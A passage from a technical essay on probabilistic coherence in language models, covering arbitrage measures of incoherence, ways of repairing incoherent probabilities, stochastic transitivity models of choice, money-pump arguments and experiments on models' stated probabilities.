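| z is at least −1 and below 0 | .4000 | Buy 1/3 |
| z is at least 0 and below 1 | .3833 | Buy 1/3 |
| z is at least −1 and below 1 | .8167 | Sell 1/3 |

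The first two ranges don't overlap and together make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to .8167, but they add up to .7833. The bettor buys tickets on the two narrow ranges for .7833/3 and sells a ticket on the wide one for .8167/3. If z lands in the wide range, one of the narrow tickets pays exactly what the bettor owes, and otherwise no ticket pays. The bettor is therefore guaranteed a profit of .0334/3, or .0111.

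The arbitrage profit is also the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent ones. To see why, imagine a game in which a bettor chooses stakes and an opponent chooses a distribution over the atoms. The bettor's expected profit can't be lower than the profit in the worst atom, so letting the opponent mix atoms doesn't change what the bettor can guarantee. By the minimax theorem, the result stays the same if the opponent has to choose first. The bettor then does best to put the whole stake on the event where the opponent's distribution differs most from the stated probability. The opponent therefore picks the distribution that makes this largest difference as small as possible:

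arbitrage profit = min over distributions π of [ max over i of |π(Eᵢ) − pᵢ| ]

Here π(Eᵢ) is the probability of event i under π. In the stock example, moving each answer by .0111 gives .4111, .3944 and .8056, which are coherent up to rounding. Any coherent set must change at least one answer by at least this much.

Because the measure can be read as a distance, it can also be used to calculate how much incoherence rounding can cause. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, so rounding moves each answer by at most .00005 and can't produce an arbitrage profit larger than that. If a model rounds to the nearest 5%, some answers move by up to .025, so a profit of .02 might be due entirely to rounding.

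A drawback of this distance is that a gap of .1 counts the same anywhere on the scale. Suppose a model gives an event and its complement probabilities of .5 and .6, or of .89 and .01. Each pair's sum is .1 away from 1, so each pair has an arbitrage profit of .05. But in the second pair, the complement's probability is 11% by the first answer and 1% by the second, a difference that would matter a lot to an insurer. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore use a different market. A trader who moves an event's probability from p to q receives ln q − ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. In this market, the guaranteed profit is about .010 for the first pair and .057 for the second. Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as inconsistent if this profit is at least .01.

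### How the problem grows

The linear program has a column for every atom, and the number of atoms grows quickly. Andrews and Sarkar sort each day's return into four ranges, so h days give 4ʰ atoms, which is 256 for four days and over a million for ten. Thirty unrelated yes-or-no events give more than a billion atoms.

Some sets of probabilities can be checked for full coherence without listing all the atoms, but probably not every set can. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) cites earlier proofs that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Another option is to check only small groups of events. With a fixed maximum group size, the work grows as a power of the number of events, far more slowly than the number of atoms can grow.

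Checking only small groups of events can miss incoherence, however. Suppose three candidates apply for one job and a model gives each a .4 chance of getting it. Any two of these probabilities are compatible, since they sum to .8, but all three sum to 1.2. A bettor restricted to two events at a time can't guarantee a profit, while one who can sell the model all three tickets is sure to make at least .2, or about .067 per ticket. A low score from a test on pairs is therefore only a lower bound on the incoherence of the whole set.

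### Rescaling and projection

Anyone who needs to use incoherent answers must first replace them with coherent ones. The simplest repair is rescaling, which divides each probability by the total. Another is least-squares projection, which picks the coherent set with the smallest sum of squared changes. If a model gives .7 for rain and .5 for no rain, rescaling divides both by 1.2 to get about .58 and .42, while projection subtracts .1 from each to get .6 and .4.

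We can compare the repairs by squared error, which adds (1 − p)² for each event that happens and p² for each that doesn't. If it rains, the error for the original answers is .3² + .5² = .34.

| | Rain | No rain | Error if it rains | Error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | .700 | .500 | .340 | .740 |
| Rescaled | .583 | .417 | .347 | .681 |
| Projected | .600 | .400 | .320 | .720 |

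Projection improves on the original answers whether or not it rains. Rescaling helps more if the day stays dry but makes the answers worse if it rains, because it takes more off the larger number, the probability of rain. In effect, rescaling favors the dry outcome without any new information about the weather.

Projection reduces the squared error by exactly .02 whether or not it rains. On a graph with the probability of rain on one axis and of no rain on the other, a rainy day is the point (1, 0), a dry day is (0, 1), and the coherent answers are the line between them. Squared error is the squared distance to the point for the actual weather. Projection moves the original answer to the line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance to either end falls by the square of the distance moved, .1² + .1² = .02. Rescaling moves towards (0, 0) instead and meets the line at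 a slant. Any probability of rain between about .588 and .608, with the rest on no rain, would have a lower squared error than the original in both cases, and rescaling just misses this range.

### Accuracy dominance

This result also holds for more than two events and for measures of error other than squared error. One set of probabilities dominates another if its total error is lower whatever happens. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves that for every incoherent set there is a coherent set that dominates it, and that nothing dominates a coherent set. The philosopher James Joyce had made a similar argument in 1998 to defend coherence on grounds of accuracy rather than betting.

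The theorem requires a finite list of events, though there can be infinitely many possible outcomes. The total error must be a sum of scores for the separate events, and each score must be proper and vary continuously with the stated probability. A score is proper if forecasters get their lowest expected error only by stating the probability they believe. Predd and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster who believes that an event has probability .6. Under squared error, the forecaster's expected error is .24 for stating .6 and .2425 for stating .65. Under absolute error, which is not proper, the expected error is .48 for stating .6 and .47 for stating .65.

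Dominance can fail if the score isn't proper. Under absolute error, the original answers of .7 and .5 score .8 if it rains and 1.2 if it doesn't. A coherent pair that gives rain the probability x scores 2(1 − x) if it rains and 2x if it doesn't. It beats the original answers only when x is above .6 in the first case and below .6 in the second, so no coherent pair beats them in both. Predd and colleagues left open whether the theorem holds for discontinuous proper scores.

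Their proof extends the picture of the line. It represents each possible outcome as a list of numbers, with a 1 for each event that happens and a 0 for each that doesn't. The coherent sets of probabilities are all the weighted averages of these lists, and together they form a convex shape, meaning one without dents. Projecting an outside point onto a convex shape brings it closer to every point of the shape, including whichever outcome occurs. For scores other than squared error, the proof replaces squared distance with a measure called a Bregman divergence, which behaves the same way. Hess and Levine add that the score improves by at least the distance from the original answers to the repaired ones, using the measure of distance that matches the score.

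The best repair therefore depends on the score. The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster by −ln p when an event with stated probability p happens and by −ln(1 − p) when it doesn't. Under this score, the repair for rain and no rain is about .604 and .396, which lowers the penalty by .043 whether or not it rains. A trader could guarantee the same amount as profit in the market of Paleka and colleagues, because that market pays traders the amount by which they improve the logarithmic score.

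The linear program's distance is a good measure of incoherence but a poor way to choose a repair. It depends only on the largest change to any answer, so several coherent sets are often tied for nearest. Suppose the model also gave .3 for a train strike, which has no logical link to the weather. The rain answers have to move by .1 in any case, so the strike probability could move anywhere between .2 and .4 without increasing the distance, whereas least squares leaves it at .3.

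### Overlapping events

Rescaling makes sense when exactly one of the listed events must happen, because the probabilities then have to sum to 1. The probabilities of overlapping events have no required sum. For example, answers of .7 for rain, .6 for wind and .4 for both are coherent even though they sum to 1.7, and dividing them by 1.7 would distort them.

A researcher could instead rescale the atoms. For the incoherent answers of .7, .6 and .2, setting the −.1 for a dry, calm day to 0 and dividing the other three atoms by their total of 1.1 gives a proper distribution. But this is a different repair from dividing the stated numbers by their total of 1.5, and both do badly on a wet and windy day:

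| | Rain | Wind | Both | Squared error on a wet, windy day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | .700 | .600 | .200 | .890 |
| Stated numbers rescaled | .467 | .400 | .133 | 1.396 |
| Atoms rescaled | .636 | .545 | .182 | 1.008 |
| Least-squares projection | .667 | .567 | .233 | .887 |

Projection moves each answer by .033, raising the probability that the day is both wet and windy and lowering the other two. The repaired answers improve on the originals in all four types of weather, though only slightly on a wet, windy day. Rescaling can't produce this repair because it always lowers every answer when the total is too high.

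Projection still requires a choice of distance. Suppose a model gives .5 and .9 for rain in response to two wordings of the same question. Least squares gives the average, .7. The distance that matches the logarithmic score instead multiplies the odds and takes the square root. The odds are 1 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the result is 3 to 1, or .75. Hess and Levine note that this distance generally gives more weight to extreme answers. The theory doesn't show which answers deserve more trust, so someone also has to decide how much each question counts. If every answer counts equally, asking about rain in five wordings and about wind in one pulls the repair towards the rain answers.

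### Repairs applied to language models

Some methods already repair a model's answers without retraining it. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) uses rescaling to reduce overconfidence. The model writes alternatives to its answer and states its confidence in each separately, and the method divides each confidence by the total. If the model gives its own answer .9 and two alternatives .6 and .5, the rescaled confidence in its answer is .9/2, or .45. Rescaling makes sense here because the answers are mutually exclusive, but the result depends on which alternatives the model generates.

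A model's stated confidences in different answers to the same question can add up to far more than 1. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 factual questions from a Qwen reasoning model and asked it how confident it was in each answer. After they grouped answers with the same meaning, the total confidence for a question differed from 1 by 5.06 on average.

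Matta and colleagues also measured confidence by the share of the 16 samples that gave each answer, and these shares sum to 1 automatically. To test whether the shares are also consistent across questions, the researchers used two-step questions, such as "In which country was the author of this novel born?" Answering the whole question correctly requires getting the second step right, so a model should be at least as confident about the second step alone, once it has been told who the author is. It was less confident about the second step on 31% of questions. Sampling error probably explains some of these cases, because a share of 16 samples can have a standard error of up to .125. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, the same researchers try to reduce incoherence by adding a penalty during training rather than repairing the probabilities afterwards.

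Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, which repairs a model's forecasts across logically related questions. It takes a forecast for one question, generates related questions and gets forecasts for those. It then replaces the answers with the prices that a trader would choose to guarantee the largest profit. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks that the method targeted, but not on other checks, and it did not make them more accurate.

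The lack of any gain in accuracy is consistent with the dominance theorem, because the theorem covers the total error on all the questions in the repaired set, whereas a forecaster's accuracy usually depends on the original questions alone. In the rain example, projection lowers the total error on a rainy day from .34 to .32, but only because the error on "Will it stay dry?" drops from .25 to .16. The error on "Will it rain?" rises from .09 to .16, so someone who cares only about that question would have done better with the original answer. The guaranteed gain is also small when the answers are only slightly incoherent.

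A repair can be useful even when full projection would take too much computing. Dragonevskiy proves that projecting onto the larger set defined by only some of the coherence conditions still lowers the squared error, whichever outcome occurs, because every possible outcome satisfies all the conditions and so lies inside that set. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) proves related guarantees for models' conditional distributions, assuming that the reference distribution is coherent, and also considers a reference that is only close to coherent. Assuming coherence is safe when the reference is the facts about tomorrow's weather, but less safe when it is what people write about the weather, since people's stated probabilities are often incoherent too.

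Repairing a set of probabilities adds no information about the world, so the repaired set can still be badly wrong. It also doesn't show which of two conflicting answers was better. Suppose a model gives .7 for rain and .5 for no rain, and the repair changes these to .6 and .4. If the true chance of rain was .7, the repair brought the second answer closer to the truth but made the first one wrong. Deciding which answer to keep takes evidence from outside the set, such as the model's record on similar questions.

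## When coherent probabilities give transitive preferences

A model can have coherent probabilities and still prefer the train to the flight, the flight to the bus and the bus to the train. Transitive preferences are also possible with badly incoherent probabilities, because transitivity depends on how the model gets from probabilities to choices. If each option has one fixed number and the model always picks the option with the higher number, its preferences are transitive whatever the numbers are. If the numbers change from prompt to prompt, or the model picks at random, coherence within each answer is not enough to guarantee transitivity.

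### One fixed number per option

The forecaster who gives .7 for rain, .6 for wind and .2 for both is offered a ticket for each event that pays €10 if the event happens. Given any two tickets, the forecaster always picks the one with the higher probability, and so prefers rain to wind, wind to "both", and rain to "both". A cycle is impossible because real numbers are transitively ordered, as Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) point out in *Transitivity of Preferences*.

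This doesn't depend on coherence, since the forecaster's three probabilities are incoherent and the ranking is still fine. If the forecaster gave .65 for "both", the ranking would still be transitive, but it would be foolish. It would put a ticket on rain and wind above a ticket on wind alone, even though the wind ticket pays whenever the other does.

### Bets with equal prizes

Preferences can become intransitive when a model produces new probabilities for each comparison. For example, a model might choose between tickets that each pay €10 if it rains tomorrow in one of three cities, Amsterdam (A), Berlin (B) or Copenhagen (C). The model is given two cities per prompt, states the probability of rain in each, and takes the ticket with the higher probability.

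| Cities in the prompt | Stated probabilities | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A .5, B .4 | A |
| B and C | B .5, C .4 | B |
| C and A | C .5, A .4 | C |

The answers to each prompt are coherent by themselves, because rain in one city has no logical link to rain in another, so any two probabilities are coherent. But the choices form a cycle. The incoherence appears only when we combine all six answers, which give each city two probabilities for the same event. A bettor could buy a ticket on Amsterdam from the model at .4 and sell one back at .5, which guarantees a profit of .1 on the two bets, or .05 per unit staked.

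If each event keeps the same probability across all the prompts, the choices can't be intransitive, because each option has one fixed number. Coherence across the whole set of answers is therefore enough to make choices between equal prizes transitive, but coherence within each prompt is not.

In a cycle of any length, at least one event's probability must change between prompts by at least the average lead. In the table, the winner leads by .1 in each of the three comparisons, for a total of .3. Each city wins once and loses once, so the differences between each city's winning and losing probabilities also add up to .3, and at least one city's probability must change by .1 or more. If a model's probability for any event never varies by more than .03 between prompts, the model can't form a cycle in which every lead is larger than .03.

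If one prompt includes a new forecast for Berlin, the model should change its probability for Berlin. Its choices then rest on different evidence, so a cycle among them doesn't show that its preferences would be cyclic if every choice used the same evidence.

### Expected utility

Most choices have more outcomes than winning or losing. Expected utility theory gives each outcome a utility and averages these, using the probabilities as weights:

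expected utility of an option = the sum of P(outcome | option) × u(outcome) over all outcomes

An agent follows the theory if it prefers options with higher expected utility. Here is an example in which arriving on time has a utility of 10, arriving late has 6 and a cancellation has 0:

| | On time | Late | Cancelled | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | .80 | .15 | .05 | 8.9 |
| Flight | .70 | .20 | .10 | 8.2 |
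| Bus | .50 | .50 | 0 | 8.0 |

Each option again has one number, its expected utility, so the ranking is transitive. Tickets with equal prizes are the special case with two outcomes, where the ticket more likely to win has the higher expected utility however much the agent values the prize.

For preferences to be transitive here, the utilities have to stay fixed as well as the probabilities. Suppose the prompt that compares the bus with the train makes the model think harder about being stranded, so the model scores a cancellation at −20 instead of 0. The train's expected utility drops to 7.9, and the model prefers the bus. In the other two prompts it still prefers the train to the flight and the flight to the bus, so its preferences form a cycle even though its probabilities are coherent and the same in all three prompts.

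Fixed but incoherent probabilities cause a different problem. If a model gave a flight a .8 probability of arriving on time and a .5 probability of arriving late, the formula would yield 8 + 3 = 11. The model's preferences would be transitive, but it would wrongly prefer this flight to one that was certain to arrive on time, which scores only 10.

### Choices that vary between samples

So far the model has always picked the option with the higher number. A sampled model may pick the train in 60 runs out of 100 and the flight in the other 40, so transitivity has to become a condition on choice probabilities. There are several versions. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, compare three of them with an example in which x beats y with probability .6 and y beats z with probability .8:

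- Weak stochastic transitivity requires x to beat z at least half the time.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires x to beat z with a probability above .6, the smaller of the two.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires a probability above .8, the larger of the two.

The weak version is equivalent to the existence of a utility function for majority choices, which assigns each option a number so that x is chosen over y at least half the time exactly when x's number is at least as high as y's. This condition is undemanding, since x could beat z only 51% of the time even if x beats y and y beats z 95% of the time each.

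#### Luce's rule

The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that each option has a positive value v and that

P(x over y) = v(x) / (v(x) + v(y))

If the train has a value of 3 and the flight a value of 2, the train is chosen 60% of the time. The odds of x over y are v(x)/v(y), so the odds of x over z are the odds of x over y times the odds of y over z. For example, probabilities of .6 and .8 correspond to odds of 1.5 and 4, which multiply to 6, or a probability of .857. If the first two odds are both at least 1, their product is at least as large as either of them, so the rule implies strong stochastic transitivity.

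Luce also showed that, as long as no choice probability is 0, his rule is equivalent to a condition with no values in it:

P(x over y) × P(y over z) × P(z over x) = P(x over z) × P(z over y) × P(y over x)

If the choices are independent, this means that a cycle in one direction is exactly as likely as a cycle in the other.

Softmax has the same form as Luce's rule, with v equal to e raised to the power of the logit, but this doesn't guarantee that a language model's choices follow the rule across pairs. The rule always holds for a single pair, since some pair of values fits any choice probability. However, the logits belong to the labels "1" and "2" in a particular prompt, and the model computes them again for every pair, so an option's logit can change between comparisons. If each option had the same logit in every comparison, the choices would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

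People often violate strong stochastic transitivity, and for understandable reasons. He and Natenzon retell an example that Luce credited to Leonard Savage, about a child who can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child still can't decide when a bell is added to the bicycle, but would always take the bicycle with the bell over the same bicycle without it. The child chooses the bicycle with the bell over the plain one with probability 1, and the plain bicycle over the pony with probability .5, so strong stochastic transitivity would require the child to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony every time.

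Something similar happens with judgements of size. In an experiment by Tversky and Russo that He and Natenzon describe, people saw pairs of rectangles and picked the larger one. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. People picked it 85% of the time over the rectangle with a similar shape to its own, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. When people compared the two smaller rectangles, they picked each 50% of the time, so strong stochastic transitivity would have required the 67% to be at least 85%.

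He and Natenzon account for such cases by dividing the difference in utility between two options by a measure of how different the options are, so that dissimilar options are harder to compare. They prove that choice probabilities fit such a model exactly when they satisfy the moderate condition. If a language model violates only the strong condition, the reason may therefore just be that some comparisons are harder for it than others.

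#### Thurstone's model

In the model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927, an option's utility varies from one choice to the next. Each time, the agent draws a utility for each option from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and picks the option with the higher draw. If the draws are independent,

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here μ is an option's average utility, σ is its standard deviation and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Since Φ(0) is .5, x is chosen over y at least half the time if and only if x's average is at least as high as y's. Each option has one fixed average, so the majority choices are transitive, a property called weak stochastic transitivity.

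Strong stochastic transitivity can fail if some options vary more than others. For example, if the utilities of the train, flight and bus have averages of 10, 5 and 4 and standard deviations of 3, 4 and 12, the train beats the flight with probability .84 and the flight beats the bus with probability .53. But the train beats the bus with probability only .69, because the bus's utility varies too much for either of the others to beat it reliably. These probabilities still satisfy the moderate condition, and He and Natenzon show that Thurstone's model always does, even when the utilities are correlated, provided the correlation isn't perfect.

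The normal distributions matter because independent random utilities with other distributions can give a majority cycle. For example, the utilities could be rolls of three dice, each equally likely to show any of its three numbers. The first die has 2, 4 and 9, the second has 1, 6 and 8, and the third has 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of nine cases. The cycle arises even though every roll of the three dice puts them in a definite order.

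### A distribution over rankings

The dice are one case of a more general account, in which the agent draws a whole ranking for each choice and follows it. The probability of choosing x over y is then the total probability of the rankings that put x above y. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) restates Block and Marschak's theorem that drawing rankings is equivalent to drawing a utility for every option from any joint distribution without ties. Luce's and Thurstone's models are special cases.

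This is coherence in the earlier sense, where the atoms are the possible rankings and the events include "the train ranks above the flight". De Finetti's theorem therefore applies to bets on which option ranks higher.

Coherence of this kind doesn't imply even weak stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model reasons before it recommends a way to travel, and in each run it settles at random on price, speed or comfort as the thing that matters:

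| What matters | Probability | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1/3 | Train, flight, bus |
| Speed | 1/3 | Flight, bus, train |
| Comfort | 1/3 | Bus, train, flight |

The train is above the flight in two of the three rankings, the flight is above the bus in two, and the bus is above the train in two. So each step of the cycle has a choice probability of 2/3, even though the model follows a transitive ranking in every run. This is the Condorcet paradox of voting theory, with runs of the model in place of voters.

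Regenwetter and colleagues give a more everyday version. An adviser meets her student three times a week. She teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearer of two meeting places. The student finds that she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time, and he doubts her rationality.

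#### The triangle inequality

What a distribution over rankings does imply is the triangle inequality:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) + P(z over x) ≤ 2

A ranking can satisfy at most two of the three comparisons, because all three together would be a cycle. The sum of the choice probabilities is the average number of comparisons that a ranking satisfies, so it can't exceed 2. The majority cycle above reaches this limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 2.

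Transitive choices don't guarantee coherent probabilities either. Suppose x beats y with probability .9, y beats z with probability .9 and x beats z with probability .6. The majority choices are transitive, with x first, y second and z third. But no distribution over rankings yields these probabilities. Any ranking can place x above y, y above z or z above x, but at most two of the three, so their probabilities can sum to at most 2. Here they sum to .9 + .9 + .4 = 2.2. A bettor who took the model's choice probabilities as prices could guarantee a profit of .2 on three unit bets, or about .067 per unit staked.

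The four examples so far compare as follows:

| Example | x over y | y over z | x over z | Weak | Strong | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's rule | .60 | .80 | .86 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thurstone's model | .84 | .53 | .69 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Three equally likely rankings | .67 | .67 | .33 | No | No | Yes |
| Transitive majorities only | .90 | .90 | .60 | Yes | No | No |

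Neither weak stochastic transitivity nor the triangle inequality implies the other, so *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) treats them as separate models of transitive choice in its study of Meta's Llama models. Regenwetter and colleagues prefer the account with rankings. They argue that a violation of weak stochastic transitivity doesn't show that anyone had intransitive preferences, and the adviser is a good example of why.

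#### What the triangle inequality can miss

Choice probabilities that satisfy the triangle inequality for every three options come from some distribution over rankings if there are at most five options, but may not if there are six or more. He and Natenzon give an example with six options in which 1 and 2 always beat 3, 4 always beats 5 and 6, 1 always beats 6, and 2 always beats 5. A ranking that fits these results can include at most one of three upsets: 3 over 4, 5 over 1 and 6 over 2. If 3 is above 4, then 1 and 2 are above 3 and so above 5 and 6, which rules out the other two upsets. If 6 is above 2, then 1 is above 6 and 2 is above 5, so 5 can't be above 1. If the choice probabilities came from a distribution over rankings, the probabilities of the three upsets would therefore sum to at most 1. In one version of the example they are .55, .35 and .35, which sum to 1.25, although every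 group of three options satisfies the triangle inequality.

Even with three options, satisfying the inequality doesn't prove that the agent has rankings. Birnbaum (2011) makes this point against Regenwetter and colleagues in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*. Suppose an agent has no rankings. Two thirds of the time it prefers train to flight, flight to bus, and bus to train, and one third of the time it has the reverse cycle. Its choice probabilities are 2/3 for each preference in the first cycle, the same as with the three rankings, so choice probabilities for pairs can't distinguish an agent that is always transitive from one that never is.

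Birnbaum's remedy is to look at the choices someone makes in one sitting, where the answers to all three questions form either a ranking or a cycle. This is harder with a language model that answers each question in a new chat, because no two answers share a sitting. If the model draws a new ranking for every question in the example above, its three answers form a cycle (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3 of the time, even though each answer follows a ranking. Tossing a fair coin for each answer would produce a cycle less often, 1/4 of the time.

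### Thresholds

One response to majority cycles is to ignore narrow majorities. If we say that a model prefers x to y only when it picks x more than two thirds of the time, a distribution over rankings can't give a cycle of three options, because three probabilities above 2/3 would sum to more than 2.

Ruling out longer cycles takes a higher threshold. A ranking can satisfy at most three of the four steps in a cycle of four options, so the average choice probability around the cycle is at most 3/4. Every step has probability 3/4 when there are four equally likely rankings, each formed by moving the top option of the previous one to the bottom. In general, ruling out cycles of up to n options takes a threshold of (n − 1)/n, which is .9 for ten options.

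Ruling out cycles still doesn't make the preferences transitive. Suppose half of a model's rankings are train > flight > bus, a quarter are flight > bus > train, and a quarter are bus > train > flight. The train beats the flight with probability .75, and the flight beats the bus with probability .75, so both count as preferences under the two-thirds rule. Transitivity would then require the model to prefer the train to the bus, but the train beats the bus with probability only .5, which doesn't count as a preference either way.

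The problem remains at any threshold t below 1. If x beats y and y beats z with probability t, the triangle inequality guarantees only that x beats z with probability at least 2t − 1, which is less than t. At t = .95, for example, the guarantee is .90. A researcher who uses a threshold should therefore expect to find no preference between some options that a transitive agent would have ranked, and shouldn't count these missing preferences as cycles.

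### Temperature

Temperature can also determine whether choice probabilities are coherent. When a model picks between two labels with a single token, dividing the logits by a temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 0.5, odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1, so a choice probability of 2/3 becomes 0.8.

Odds above 1 stay above 1 when the temperature changes, so the majority choice for each pair stays the same. If the choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity at one temperature, they satisfy it at every other. The same is true of Luce's rule, because raising every v to the power of 1/T gives another set of values.

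The triangle inequality, by contrast, can hold at one temperature and fail at another. If each step of a cycle has a choice probability of 2/3 at a temperature of 1, the sum is exactly 2. At a temperature of .5 the sum is 2.4, and no distribution over rankings can produce the choices. With greedy decoding each step has a probability of 1, so the model follows the cycle every time. Raising the temperature lowers the sum. In the incoherent example, the probabilities of .9, .9 and .6 become .75, .75 and about .55 at a temperature of 2, and the sum around the cycle falls from 2.2 to about 1.95. So a model can satisfy the triangle inequality just because the temperature was raised.

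Lowering the temperature can also change the majorities when a model writes out its reasoning before choosing. Suppose the first token of the reasoning is "price" with probability .4, "speed" with .3 and "comfort" with .3, and the model always picks the train after "price" and the flight after the other two. At a temperature of 1, it picks the flight 60% of the time. At a temperature of .25, "price" has a probability of about .61, so it picks the train most of the time.

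### Money pumps

The usual argument for transitivity is that a preference cycle can cost an agent money. For example, an agent with a train ticket might prefer the train to the flight, the flight to the bus, and the bus to the train. It will pay €1 to swap the train for the bus, €1 to swap the bus for the flight, and €1 to swap the flight for the train. It now has its original ticket and €3 less, and the seller can start again. The argument assumes that an agent will pay at least a small amount to get an option it prefers.

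A well-known objection is that an agent with foresight would see this coming. Suppose the seller charges only for the last swap and the agent knows all three offers in advance. It can then reason backwards from the end:

- At the third offer, it would pay €1 to swap the flight for the train.
- Accepting the second offer therefore means ending up with the train and €1 less. The agent prefers the bus, which it already has by then, so it would refuse.
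- Accepting the first offer therefore means ending up with the bus, which it prefers to the train, so it accepts.

The agent finishes with a bus ticket and has paid nothing.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson accepts this objection to the standard argument. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), he replies with a different set of offers, the Upfront Money Pump, in which the agent has to pay first. It starts with the train ticket again:

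| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | Keeps the train, pays €1, no more offers | Goes to the second offer |
| Second | Swaps the train for the flight, no more offers | Goes to the third offer |
| Third | Swaps the train for the bus | Keeps the train, pays nothing |

At the third offer the agent would take the bus, because it prefers the bus to the train. The second offer is therefore a choice between the flight and the bus, and the agent would take the flight. That makes the first offer a choice between the flight and the train with €1 less, and the agent prefers the train. Because it looks ahead in this way, it pays €1 to keep a ticket that it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

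The order of the offers also answers an objection to backward induction. In some other money pumps, the agent has to predict what it would do after making an irrational choice, and it is unclear why it should expect to be rational after that. In the Upfront Money Pump, accepting any offer ends the sequence, so we only need to assume that the agent is rational, and expects to be rational, at points it can reach without making an irrational choice.

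An agent that could decide in advance to refuse all three offers, and stick to that decision, would also keep its ticket and its money. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that what is rational at each offer depends only on what the agent can still get, an assumption he defends separately. An agent might instead say that paying €1 for a ticket it could have kept for free is a different and worse outcome than having the ticket and €1 less. Gustafsson answers that without some limit on such distinctions, any series of choices could count as rational.

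The case against missing preferences is weaker. Suppose an agent has no preference between the train and the flight, and still has none if the train comes with €1 less. It might swap the train for the flight, and then the flight for the train with €1 less. But its preferences don't require the second swap, and if it refuses, the seller has only exchanged one ticket for another. The preferences that a threshold leaves out are of this kind, so a seller might make money from the agent but can't be sure to.

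Gustafsson's argument is about whether cyclic preferences are rational, and he says explicitly that it doesn't depend on how likely anyone is to meet a money pump. A cycle in a model's answers therefore doesn't mean the model will lose money. But the simplest money pump could work on a model that handles each offer in a separate chat, because the model can't foresee the later offers.

The argument also assumes that preferences stay the same throughout, but sampled choices may change. If the adviser paid to move her meeting from the library to the coffee shop on a Friday, she would get something she wanted that day. But random choices can lose money without any cycle. Suppose a model picks the train over the bus 60% of the time, and a one-cent fee doesn't change that rate. A seller who keeps offering to swap its ticket for the other one, for one cent, needs about four offers, on average, to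 bring it back to its original ticket with two cents less. These choices fit Luce's rule, so even strong stochastic transitivity doesn't protect an agent that ignores small fees and chooses at random.

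## Experiments on stated probabilities

The usual way to test stated probabilities is to ask a model about related events in separate chats and check whether the answers are consistent. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, did this with four models that are now old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather on a random day in England in 2025 (such as rainy and cold) and half about politics and society (such as Britain and Greece leaving the EU). For each pair, they asked for the probability of A, of B, and of combinations such as "A and B", "A or B" and "B and not A".

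They then combined the answers into eight expressions from psychology, called probabilistic identities, which equal zero for any coherent forecaster. Two of them are:

Z₁ = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

Z₃ = P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

Z₁ adds two answers and subtracts two, while Z₃ adds two and subtracts one. Other identities have two more positive terms than negative ones. When people answer such questions, an identity's average value is near zero if it is balanced like Z₁, above zero if it is like Z₃, and about twice as far above zero if it has two extra positive terms. All four models showed the same pattern, although the larger model in each family deviated less.

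Zhu and Griffiths also asked each question five times at a temperature of 1. The answers varied most when their average was near .5 and least when it was near 0 or 1, so a graph of variance against average forms an upside-down U. People's repeated judgments show the same pattern. This pattern is partly arithmetic, since answers between 0 and 1 that average .02 cannot vary much.

### The Bayesian Sampler

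A theory of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler accounts for both patterns. It assumes that a forecaster has a coherent underlying probability θ for each event but can't read it off directly. Instead, the forecaster draws N samples, such as imagined days, counts how often the event happens, and combines the count with a prior that favours middling probabilities. The prior works like β extra samples in which the event happens and β in which it doesn't, so on average

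stated probability = (Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

This pulls every answer towards .5. With eight samples and β = 1, the forecaster's answers would average:

| Event | Underlying probability | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | .50 | .50 |
| Cold | .30 | .34 |
| Rain and cold | .20 | .26 |
| Cold and no rain | .10 | .18 |
| Rain or cold | .60 | .58 |

Here Z₁ = .50 + .34 − .26 − .58 = 0, because the errors cancel, and Z₃ = .50 + .18 − .58 = .10, because one error is left over. The theory also predicts the upside-down U, because a count of random samples varies most when θ is .5.

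A rival theory keeps the samples but replaces the prior with random noise that corrupts some of them. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that they can't distinguish the two theories with their data. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because predicting the next word can be described as a form of Bayesian inference. That description assumes the order of the data doesn't matter, which they concede may not be true of tokens. Their explanation of why the models resemble people is therefore a conjecture, though the resemblance itself is better supported, at least for models of that period.

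### Ten checks on forecasts

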